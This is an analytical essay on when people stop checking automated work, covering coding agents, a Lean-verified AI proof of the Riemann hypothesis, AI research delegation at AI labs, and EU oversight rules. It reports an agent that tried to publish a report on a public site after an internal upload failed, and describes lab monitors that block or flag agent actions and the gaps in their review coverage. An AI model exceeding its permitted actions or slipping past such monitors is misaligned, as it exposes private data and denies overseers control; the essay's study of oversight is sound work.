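An engineer who saves an hour by skipping a check may not save the company an hour, because some of the work may shift to someone else. In Atlassian's 2026 survey, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

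Tests protect engineers less when the agent that writes the code also writes the tests. If the agent misunderstands what a program should do, it can build the same mistake into both, and the tests will pass. Ardan Labs reports that 58 percent of developers in the Stack Overflow survey used AI to write or improve tests. Google Cloud (2025) found that making more changes led to instability in organizations without strong automated testing, good version control and fast feedback.

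Other mistakes are hard to undo. Restoring an old version of the code does not make a leaked password or a patient's records private again. Customers, who never chose the agent's settings, would bear much of that harm, while the engineer and employer benefit from faster work. An engineer could reasonably skip approval on a private prototype but insist on it for a hospital's database.

Developers' reluctance to use AI on production systems suggests that many recognize this difference. But an agent can take dangerous actions even on a safe task. Anthropic describes an engineer who asked an agent for a routine upload of a report. The agent failed to upload it to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. Without that block, a reviewer who saw only the finished work would have found out after the report was public.

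## Researchers handing experiments and proof-checking to AI

Software engineers let coding agents act alone partly because tests expose many mistakes within minutes. A false scientific result, however, can stay in a journal for years while others build on it. Researchers can catch mistakes faster in some fields than in others, and the work they give to AI varies accordingly. Scientists mostly use AI for help with reading and writing. Mathematicians have accepted an AI-assisted proof that nobody had time to read in full, because programs can check every step. Researchers at AI companies hand whole experiments to agents but still decide what to study and which models to release.

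### Surveys of scientists

Scientists' use of AI has grown while their opinion of it has become more cautious. The publisher Wiley surveyed 2,430 researchers for its 2025 report *ExplanAItions* and found that 84 percent used AI, up from 57 percent a year earlier. The share who worried about errors and hallucinations, meaning false statements that an AI presents as fact, rose from 51 to 64 percent. Respondents in 2024 thought AI already did better than people at more than half of the tasks Wiley listed, but by 2025 that had fallen to less than a third.

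Researchers may have learned AI's limits by using it, whereas experience with Auto-GCAS raised the trust of both pilots and engineers. Or the people who took up AI in 2025 may have been more skeptical than the enthusiasts who had started earlier. Wiley's two samples differed, so its figures can't separate these explanations. The models of 2025 were much weaker than today's, so researchers might rate AI higher now.

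Elsevier, another publisher, found much lower use. Its 2025 survey of more than 3,200 researchers, *Researcher of the Future*, found that 58 percent used AI tools at work, up from 37 percent in 2024. The gap between the two publishers' 2025 figures is larger than the growth Elsevier found in a year. Differences in question wording and recruitment probably explain most of the gap, so the upward trend is more reliable than either figure. Both companies earn money from AI products or licensing, which gives them a reason to present AI as a normal part of research.

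Many scientists object to letting AI judge other people's work. When the journal Nature surveyed about 5,000 researchers in 2025, more than 90 percent thought it acceptable to have AI edit or translate a paper, and about 65 percent thought it acceptable to have AI generate text. But more than 60 percent objected to having AI write a first peer-review report, although 57 percent would let a reviewer ask it questions about the manuscript. Far fewer had used AI on their own papers, with 28 percent having used it to edit and about 8 percent to write a first draft.

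These answers mostly concern writing and reviewing. They don't show whether scientists would let an AI run an experiment without supervision, which is closer to what pilots and doctors have had to consider.

### How a proof checker works

Most mathematicians accept a long proof because they trust the few specialists who have read it and found no mistake. Those specialists may read a respected author's work more charitably than a stranger's. A proof checker makes most of this trust unnecessary.

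Lean, the checker that mathematicians used for the Riemann hypothesis, is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof, accepting a step only if it follows, by fixed logical rules, from axioms, definitions and theorems that the kernel has already accepted. Lean's website calls this a "minimal trusted kernel".

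The tools that find the proof don't have to be reliable. If the kernel works correctly, it will accept only the right proof, even if an AI also submits a thousand wrong ones. Programmers can also write more kernels in other languages and run the same proof through all of them, so a false proof would have to exploit a fault in every kernel to be accepted.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told the Simons Foundation for *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians especially love how it lets them collaborate with people they have never met. The article describes a workshop where participants spent five eight-hour days finishing a Lean proof of the prime number theorem. The amount of expert labor needed for a theorem already in textbooks explains why mathematicians rarely formalized their work before AI could help.

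The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes the de Bruijn factor, which measures the burden of formalizing a proof by dividing the length of the formal proof by the length of the human one. It says the factor is probably especially large in theoretical computer science, where few researchers have used Lean.

A proof checker cannot determine whether a formal theorem matches what its author meant. In April 2025, Logan (2025) offered the Lean community a formalization of the Riemann hypothesis that reportedly compiled without errors or gaps, and invited people to look for flaws in it. Another member posted a similar project in May. Floris van Doorn replied that the community was not interested in "AI-generated slop" (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). Because code can compile without proving the result in its title, experts would have had to read each project closely to learn what it proved.

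Eighteen months later, the same community certified an AI-assisted proof within a day. Its members may dislike AI-written messages as much as before, but this time they could compare the theorem with a statement that other mathematicians had already written and checked.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It says that every zero of the function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude.

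The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take one person about 24 years of full-time work to read at ten seconds a line. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

| Question | Who or what answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had read it |
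| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| Does it prove that statement and not a different one? | Two independent programs compared them |
| Is every step valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers, in different programming languages |

Only the first answer depended on people's mathematical judgment. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so Alpöge and Claude could not have worded it to make their task easier.

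On the day of the release, Andrew Sutherland of MIT published *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which reports that all 175,187 parts of the proof compiled and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because an author could "prove" a theorem by declaring it as a new axiom. One independent checker checked the full proof in about 28 minutes, and another in just over three. Two older checker versions did not accept the proof because they could not handle one kind of definition, but newer software later accepted it.

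Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so an Anthropic product helped check a proof found with an Anthropic model. This would be a serious conflict of interest for a human referee, but it matters much less here because Sutherland published the files and commands, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks.

The Lean statement means that if zeta of *s* is zero, *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The condition on *n* excludes the known zeros at the negative even integers. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but *s* = 1 has to be excluded explicitly because a function in Lean must return a value for every input.

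If the theorem's author had made the small change of letting *n* be any complex number, the theorem would have been true but empty. Every *s* equals −2(*n* + 1) when *n* is −*s*/2 − 1, so the condition would have excluded every zero. Every checker would still have accepted the proof, and only a person who knows what the hypothesis is supposed to mean would have objected.

The release also proves the matching result for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* notes that these statements come from the release itself, so they had not received the same scrutiny in advance. Two of them depend on a strict inequality. If the author had written "at least zero" instead of "more than zero", they would have covered real zeros in the wrong place and been false. That sort of slip is fairly safe because nobody could then have completed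 the proof, but errors that make a theorem easier to prove are dangerous.

Mathematicians were certain that the first version of the proof was correct before they understood it. The Lean and Mathlib communities said they looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas. A 76,000-line version, less than half a percent of the original length, appeared on November 25. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks confirmed it too.

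Papers whose proofs haven't been formally checked can still contain ordinary mistakes. On October 6, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The company withdrew the three after finding that a sign error undermined an argument and work that depended on it. A proof checker would have rejected a step that relied on the wrong sign.

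### Papers their authors may not understand

AI has made it much easier to write papers, even on important problems, with valid proofs that the authors cannot explain. In response, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. The program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) describes them. Each author can submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers can both use AI.

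The limit on submissions per author has not kept the total low. The conference's public list had 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as earlier editions drew. A per-author limit does little if many more people can now write a plausible paper. Checking proofs by computer could save reviewers a lot of time, but someone still has to decide which correct results deserve attention.

The video is a fairly weak test of understanding, because an author can rehearse an AI-written explanation. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake. According to Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026), a group of theory faculty has proposed something closer to live questioning for hiring. They want committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

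Both proposals allow AI in research but try to preserve the link between a publication and its author's ability, because hiring and promotion depend on that link. A long list of papers used to be decent evidence that someone could do mathematics. If an AI supplied the main ideas, the list may mostly show that the person had access to a good model and the judgment to choose problems for it. Theorists seem willing to let machines check their work as long as people still decide whose work is valued.

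### Research tasks at OpenAI

AI research has no equivalent of Lean's kernel. An experiment can run without errors and still test the wrong thing. OpenAI nevertheless gives its agents a growing share of the work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

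A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, measured how well agents did on the tasks researchers gave them. The table combines figures from both reports.

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks completed | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's daily use, at list prices | More than $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |

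The hours are the time a person would need. At $2,400 a day, the total is $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days, though OpenAI presumably pays less than the list price to run its own models. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks writing inference code, which serves a finished model to its users. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed during the year. Some of the improvement could come from researchers learning what to delegate.

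The method may also overstate the agents' success rates. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents' failures are harder to recognize than their successes, the true rates are lower than reported.

A researcher can sensibly delegate to an agent that usually fails. If a task would take the researcher three hours, checking the agent's answer takes half an hour, and the agent succeeds 46 percent of the time, then delegating and redoing the failures takes 2.1 hours on average (0.5 + 0.54 × 3). Even at a 25 percent success rate, the average is 2.75 hours, which saves 15 minutes. But the calculation assumes that the researcher recognizes every failure. High use is weak evidence that researchers trust the agents, since they may delegate only because checking is quick.

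Opinions inside OpenAI fit this distinction. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. But people the company interviewed criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited humans with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying better than AI at coming up with ideas.

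In an outside test, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its own work. The six included the two that rank highest on its overall capability index, but none met the standard it sets for staff, according to its *Our latest work*.

Companies' research is much harder for outsiders to check than a Lean proof. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate (uncertainty range 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, much as mathematicians once had to trust a referee.

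### What people at AI companies still approve

OpenAI says people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Its usage data partly support this, because high-level planning accounted for very little of what its agents wrote. Over the six months before the September report, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

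Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The scale ran from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Leading a task meant doing most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and Claude did none of the measured work fully alone. However, the ratings relied on Anthropic's own AI, because Claude investigated how staff did each type of task and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

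AI agents can be supervised without a person looking at each action. According to Anthropic figures reported in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude-based agents made more than a billion decisions in August. A monitoring system that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. Another system reviews completed actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which go to people.

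People see roughly one in 2,000 of the transcripts that the system flags as suspicious. This may be a good use of their time, given how badly the testers in Anthropic's own experiment did when they had to approve every command. But if the system ranks a dangerous case 51st in a week, a person may never see it. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data, and they could check how often this happens by reading a random sample of the flagged transcripts that people didn't see.

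OpenAI wants people to decide whether a frontier training run should continue. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that companies write structured safety documentation before continuing one. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior managers would review the documentation, and each could veto the run. They might include the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews.

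Automatic systems can stop the work without waiting for anyone. Under the proposal, a run would pause if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Sedasys divided authority similarly, letting the machine cut the dose but only a clinician raise it. This arrangement protects against slow or inattentive people, but less against managers under pressure to release a model, because everyone with a veto works for the company.

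### Do AI experts trust AI more?

People who study or build AI expect much more good from it than other people do. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compares 2024 surveys of 1,013 AI experts in the United States and 5,410 American adults.

| Opinion | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
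| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more that regulation will not go far enough | 56% | 58% |
| Little or no confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The gap almost disappears on the questions about control. If experts' optimism came from a general willingness to depend on AI, we would expect them to worry less about regulation and the companies. Pew did not ask whether respondents would let an AI make an important decision without supervision, so the survey tests that explanation only indirectly.

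The experts' confidence in the companies also seems to depend on where they work. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or none, compared with 39 percent of those at private firms. Company researchers may know about safeguards that outsiders can't see, or they may think better of the industry that pays them. This result contrasts with the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's argument that people close to a technology's development are often less certain about it than people who only use it.

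Expecting AI to become very capable can be a reason to trust it less, because a more capable system can do more harm and so needs more supervision. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

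Company leaders have made the same connection. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes realizing in 2023 that machines smarter than people would arrive within a lifetime. The essay, published the same day as the company's report on its research intern, calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination rather than more trust in such machines. Pachocki also hopes that the industry will slow down (Jeremy Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

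Such statements have commercial uses, since a warning about a product's power also advertises it. The companies have made some sacrifices for caution, though. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. But it soon moved some of the computing power from its most restricted models to experiments on others, so the restrictions slowed research less than they slowed those models.

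### The dispute over giving decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much authority AI should eventually have. Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think it should in many cases. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, spoke in favor of keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

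Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to give up their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He distinguished letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car, from letting it govern society, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

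The report does not establish what most of Anthropic's staff believe, because "some employees" could be a handful. Altman and Wang run competing businesses and stood to gain from the contrast. Any employees who do want a future AI to make decisions may still not trust today's models to publish a file without permission.

Amodei's distinction between a task and government leaves out much of what AI companies already delegate. An agent that chooses which experiment to run next is completing a task, but many such choices together can determine what the next model is like. A person may approve the model's release without seeing any of those choices.

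## What predicts where the human is removed

Mathematicians accepted a program's check of a proof that nobody had read in full, while airlines must still keep two pilots at the controls. Stated trust can't explain the difference, because most airline pilots like the automation they have, and many scientists have become warier of AI. Professions may be defending their work against rivals, or people may judge a technology differently depending on how close they are to it. National culture, cost, who suffers from a mistake, who can refuse and how easily people can detect errors may also matter. Of the five factors in the table below, ease of checking best fits the outcomes of the nine cases. A sixth, whether the change threatens the profession's jobs or income, may fit slightly better.

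### Professions defending their work

In *The System of Professions*, a 1988 study of England, France and the United States, Andrew Abbott argues that professions compete for jurisdiction. He divides their work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. A doctor, for example, identifies a disease, reasons about what to do and then acts. In his account, abstract knowledge distinguishes professions from other occupations and lets them redefine their tasks, "defend them from interlopers, and seize new problems" (quoted in *The professions as an object of study*, 2008).

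New technology can weaken a profession's hold on its work or create new work to compete for. A review of Abbott's book, also called *The system of professions*, describes how one profession may take the work from another, as psychotherapists did from the clergy, or share it, as lawyers and accountants do.

The theory suggests that a profession will resist a machine that moves its work to a rival profession, but may give up routine tasks as long as its members still make the diagnoses. Sedasys fits the theory well, because it would have let gastroenterologists use propofol without anesthesiologists. The Swedish radiologists gave up many second readings but still made every diagnosis.

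However, Abbott's theory is better at predicting which professions will resist automation than whether they will succeed. Utah's medical board objected to AI prescription renewals but failed to stop them. Anesthesiologists opposed Sedasys, but payment rules may have hurt its sales more. The theory is also about competition between professions, but software engineers gave up approving commands without any other profession taking over the task.

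### The certainty trough

MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, argues that users who are committed to a technology but don't build it doubt it least. The people who build it have some doubts because they know its weak points. Outsiders and people committed to a rival technology doubt it most. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the builders, the line dips in the middle, which gives the trough its name.

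Patriot fits this pattern. Hawley had worked on the system for years and warned about its automatic mode, while the Army trained its crews to trust the software. Other cases don't fit it well. The engineers who worked on Auto-GCAS were at least as willing as the pilots to let it act alone. AI experts at private firms had more confidence in AI companies than university experts did, and Anthropic thinks users give its agents too little freedom. Companies' public statements may hide their engineers' private doubts, so these examples don't refute MacKenzie.

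Even an accurate account of how confidence varies would not show who decides on staffing. The trough would matter most if the people who buy or command a system were also the users who doubt it least. The Army leaders who made Patriot's automatic mode the default may be an example.

### National culture

National culture could help explain why countries treat the same task differently. In the 12-nation survey, pilots' attitudes to automation varied far more between countries than between airlines. But laws and payment systems also vary between countries. Most of the nine cases are American, and national culture can't explain why the United States put automatic recovery into fighters while its hospitals mostly ignored automated sedation.

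### Comparing the nine cases

The table rates each case on five possible predictors. "Harm" means who suffers when the system fails, and "power to block" means whether the profession whose work the system would take over can block it.

| Case | Stated trust | Harm | Power to block | Ease of checking | Cost pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 collision avoidance | High among test pilots | The pilot | Could switch it off | Fairly easy, in test flights | Weak until 2003 | Removed for a few seconds |
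| Air Force drone landing | No survey | Mostly the aircraft | Strong, through the service's budget | Easy, after each landing | Grew with the move to small bases | Hand-landing crews removed, years late |
| Patriot | No survey, but training encouraged trust | Friendly pilots and the crew | Very little | Hard, with few real attacks | Time mattered more than money | Removed by automatic fire, later restored |
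| AI targeting advice | Slightly favorable among officers | Mostly other people | Limited | Hard, especially during a war | Strong | Commander kept, support staff cut |
| Single-pilot cruise | Favorable to existing automation | Pilots and passengers | Strong, through unions | Hard, because emergencies are rare | Strong | Kept |
| Sedasys | No survey, but the profession's society objected | Patients | Some before approval, little after | Fairly easy, from oxygen levels | Strong for insurers, weak for buyers | Kept in most hospitals |
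| Second reader in breast screening | Favorable in a different group of radiologists | Patients | Probably strong | Slow, but a trial can count missed cancers | Strong, from staff shortages | Removed for most women in the trial |
| Coding agents | Mostly depends on checking | Customers and employers | Strong, through a setting | Easy for most mistakes | Strong | Approval of each action often removed |
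| Proof-checking | Scientists cautious about AI | Reputations and later research | Strong | Very easy, with a proof checker | Strong, given 17 million lines | Human reading removed |

In six cases, people stopped performing, approving or checking a step, at least for a time. In the other three, commanders still approve targets, airliners still fly with two pilots, and clinicians still manage most sedation.

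Ease of checking matches seven of these nine outcomes. People gave up the step in five of the six cases where mistakes were fairly easy to detect, and kept it in two of the three where detection was hard. A plausible reason is that when errors are easy to count, an organization can learn how often the machine fails before it removes anyone. In software, early detection also lets engineers repair most mistakes before they do much harm.

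Trust is a worse predictor of where the human is removed. Of the six cases with survey evidence, only the F-16 pilots and the radiologists clearly fit the idea that trust leads to removal. The software engineers' trust depended partly on ease of checking, since nearly half of those surveyed trusted AI only when they could easily verify its output.

Whether professionals risk their own lives is also a poor predictor, since fighter pilots and airline pilots both do, but their cases had opposite outcomes. A broader rule, that people stay wherever a mistake could easily kill someone, fits six cases. It correctly predicts removal for drone landing, code and proofs, but wrongly predicts that people would stay in the F-16, Patriot and breast screening cases.

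Cost pressure was strong in most cases, including all three where people stayed, so it can't explain the difference by itself. The size of the savings can also mislead. With Sedasys, the savings would have gone mostly to insurers, not to the practices buying the machine.

A profession's power to block automation predicts very few outcomes, because several professions with strong power used it to hand work over. Engineers did so by changing a setting, and mathematicians by accepting a computer's check. Power determines whose interests count, but those interests can favor automation. Airline pilots would lose jobs if cockpit crews shrank, whereas mathematicians lost only the task of reading 17 million lines.

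Abbott's theory suggests another predictor, which is whether the profession would lose jobs or income if people were removed. The table doesn't include it. Airline pilots and anesthesiologists faced the clearest threat, and people stayed in both cases. Only targeting doesn't fit, so this predictor matches eight of the nine cases, one more than ease of checking. But the count depends on debatable ratings. It falls to seven if the drone crews' loss of their landing specialty counts as a threat, and to six if coding agents also threaten engineers' jobs.

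### Cases that fit badly

The Army gave Patriot's software authority to fire even though few real attacks had tested it in crowded airspace. The need for speed explains this better than how easily the software could be checked. If a person can't respond before a missile arrives, commanders may accept a machine whose errors they can't measure well. After the friendly-fire deaths, the Air Force required its approval for every shot. This fits the idea that people keep control when checking is hard, although a few disastrous errors prompted the change, not a new way to count errors.

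Sedasys is an exception in the opposite direction. Its sensors could detect low oxygen within seconds, and a trial had compared it with ordinary sedation, yet few hospitals bought it. Easy checking made it possible to remove the human but did not give hospitals a reason to pay for the machine.

Drone landing matched the pattern only after a delay. The Global Hawk landed itself for years while pilots in the same service landed Predators by hand, although a bad landing was equally obvious with either drone. The design of the control station, the budget and pilots' attachment to flying all explain the delay better.

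### The limits of nine cases

Nine cases can't prove a cause, especially when whoever chose and rated them already knew the outcomes. Someone who considered a two-year wait for cancer results too slow could rate breast screening as hard to check. Ease of checking would then correctly predict six of the nine outcomes instead of seven, which is no better than predicting removal every time.

Chance could easily produce the result. If the six "easy" and three "hard" ratings were shuffled at random among the nine cases, they would match at least seven outcomes about 23 percent of the time. If five unrelated predictors each had that chance, at least one would match at least seven outcomes about 72 percent of the time.

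The causation could also run the other way, with people making work easier to check because they already want to automate it. Engineers write automated tests partly so they can release code without rereading every line, and mathematicians built proof checkers partly to avoid relying on referees.

Comparisons within a profession are more convincing, because training and status differ less. Developers use AI far more often to write code in areas they know well than to run production systems. AI researchers delegate experiments with clear goals but still choose what to study. Ease of checking is a more plausible explanation for such differences than culture. But the tasks also differ in how much harm a mistake can do, so these comparisons don't isolate one cause.

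### Direct comparisons between groups

A better way to test for differences between professions is to give several groups the same task, as Logg, Minson and Moore did in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). People made estimates and forecasts, received advice and could then revise their answers. The researchers measured how far each answer moved toward the advice. For example, someone who guessed 40, received advice of 60 and then answered 45 would have moved 25 percent of the way.

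US national security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. But the West Point cadets seemed to benefit from resisting an AI. The results are compatible because the cadets' AI was wrong half the time, while the forecasters discounted advice that would have helped them. Both groups may have been cautious because they were confident in their own judgment, whatever they thought of machines.

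Pak compared 53 West Point cadets with 59 civilian students and 36 older adults. All three groups read 16 short stories about everyday technology, such as a weather radio, automatic bill payment and a pacemaker, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the character in each story should trust the technology.

| Average trust | Cadets | Students | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable technology | 4.5 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
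| Unreliable technology | 4.8 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Technology that gives information | 5.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Technology that decides or acts | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.1 |

Cadets and students did not differ significantly in overall trust and scored almost identically on a complacency scale, but their trust depended on different things. Students trusted reliable technology much more than unreliable technology, while reliability had no significant effect on cadets' trust. Cadets instead trusted technology that informed a person more than technology that acted, especially in health care, where their average trust fell from 6.2 to 2.7. A survey only about automation in general would have missed these differences.

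Pak suggests that military training encourages cadets to treat automation as a teammate, which could explain why they still trusted it after it failed. The experiment didn't test this explanation. Each combination of conditions also used only one story, so a reaction to pacemakers could look like a reaction to automated decisions. The paper's sample text presents the pacemaker as reliable and the weather radio as unreliable, but its list of stories reverses them. This may be only a labeling mistake, but it makes the result on reliability harder to trust.

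Later evidence also suggests that cadets' insensitivity to reliability isn't a fixed trait. In the 2025 targeting experiment, cadets changed their answers more often when they heard the adviser had been extensively tested. How cadets rate a story about someone else's bank account may tell us little about how they respond to military advice.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) shows that two groups can rely on AI equally little for different reasons. With an AI's help, members of the public judged whether statements were true. The researchers estimated how much weight people gave to their own evidence and to the AI's, and compared the results with those from the earlier chest X-ray experiment, where correct reasoning would give each source a weight of 1.

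| Group | Weight on own evidence | Weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Online participants | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Suppose yes and no start out equally likely, a person's own evidence alone suggests a 25 percent chance of yes, and the AI's independent evidence alone suggests 80 percent. Combining them correctly gives 57 percent. With the estimated weights, a radiologist would arrive at about 36 percent and an online participant at about 34 percent, so both would wrongly answer no. The radiologist undervalues the AI's evidence, while the online participant mainly overvalues their own.

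Radiologists might therefore benefit from seeing the AI's record, and the public from seeing their own. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting the online participants' overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their neglect of the AI. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. That would fit the national security result, but the radiologists and online participants did different tasks with different AI systems, so profession may not explain the difference between them.

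### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Rules that rely on human oversight assume that people can catch a machine's mistakes. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include parts of education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

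- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the law names explicitly;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

The law requires these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate" and does not generally require a person to approve each decision. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

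These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in a regulation that took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must now comply from December 2, 2027, and systems built into regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

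Article 14 would directly affect few of the nine cases. The AI Act excludes military systems, and ordinary coding agents and proof checkers are not high-risk uses. AI for breast screening is the clearest example of what Article 14 could cover, but the Commission can limit the Act's requirements where medical device rules already contain similar ones.

Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Wrong suggestions lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan despite their training. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on the companies that supply AI and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier can warn radiologists about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many scans they must read in an hour.

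Regulators also have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments, and these could give very different results. Claude Code's permission prompts would do well on a checklist, because they show the command and let the user refuse it, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. An experiment of that kind measures whether people notice mistakes, rather than just whether they have a chance to.

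### Sending uncertain cases to people

The fact-checking study tested another arrangement, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. The statements came from Wikipedia, and the AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers adjusted its probabilities to match how often statements were true.

In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true, after seeing an AI's probability that each one was. *V*(*x*) is the share of their judgments that were right when the AI's probability was *x*. The AI alone would be right with probability *x* if it answered "true" and 1 − *x* if it answered "false", so to get the most correct answers, a designer should give a case to a person only when *V*(*x*) is higher than both.

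People did better than if they had followed the AI when its probability was between about 33 and 69 percent, and worse outside that range. At 50 percent, following the AI was no better than guessing, while people were right about 62 percent of the time.

The researchers then tested several arrangements on about 2,000 new participants. The figure for AI alone is a calculation.

| Who decided | Correct |
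|---|---|
| People, without the AI's prediction | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's prediction | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its prediction | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its prediction | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than having people decide every case with the AI's help, and it cut the average human time per statement from about 45 to 20 seconds. Showing people the AI's prediction in the uncertain cases added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the gain came from choosing whether a person or the AI decided each case, rather than from having both work on the same case.

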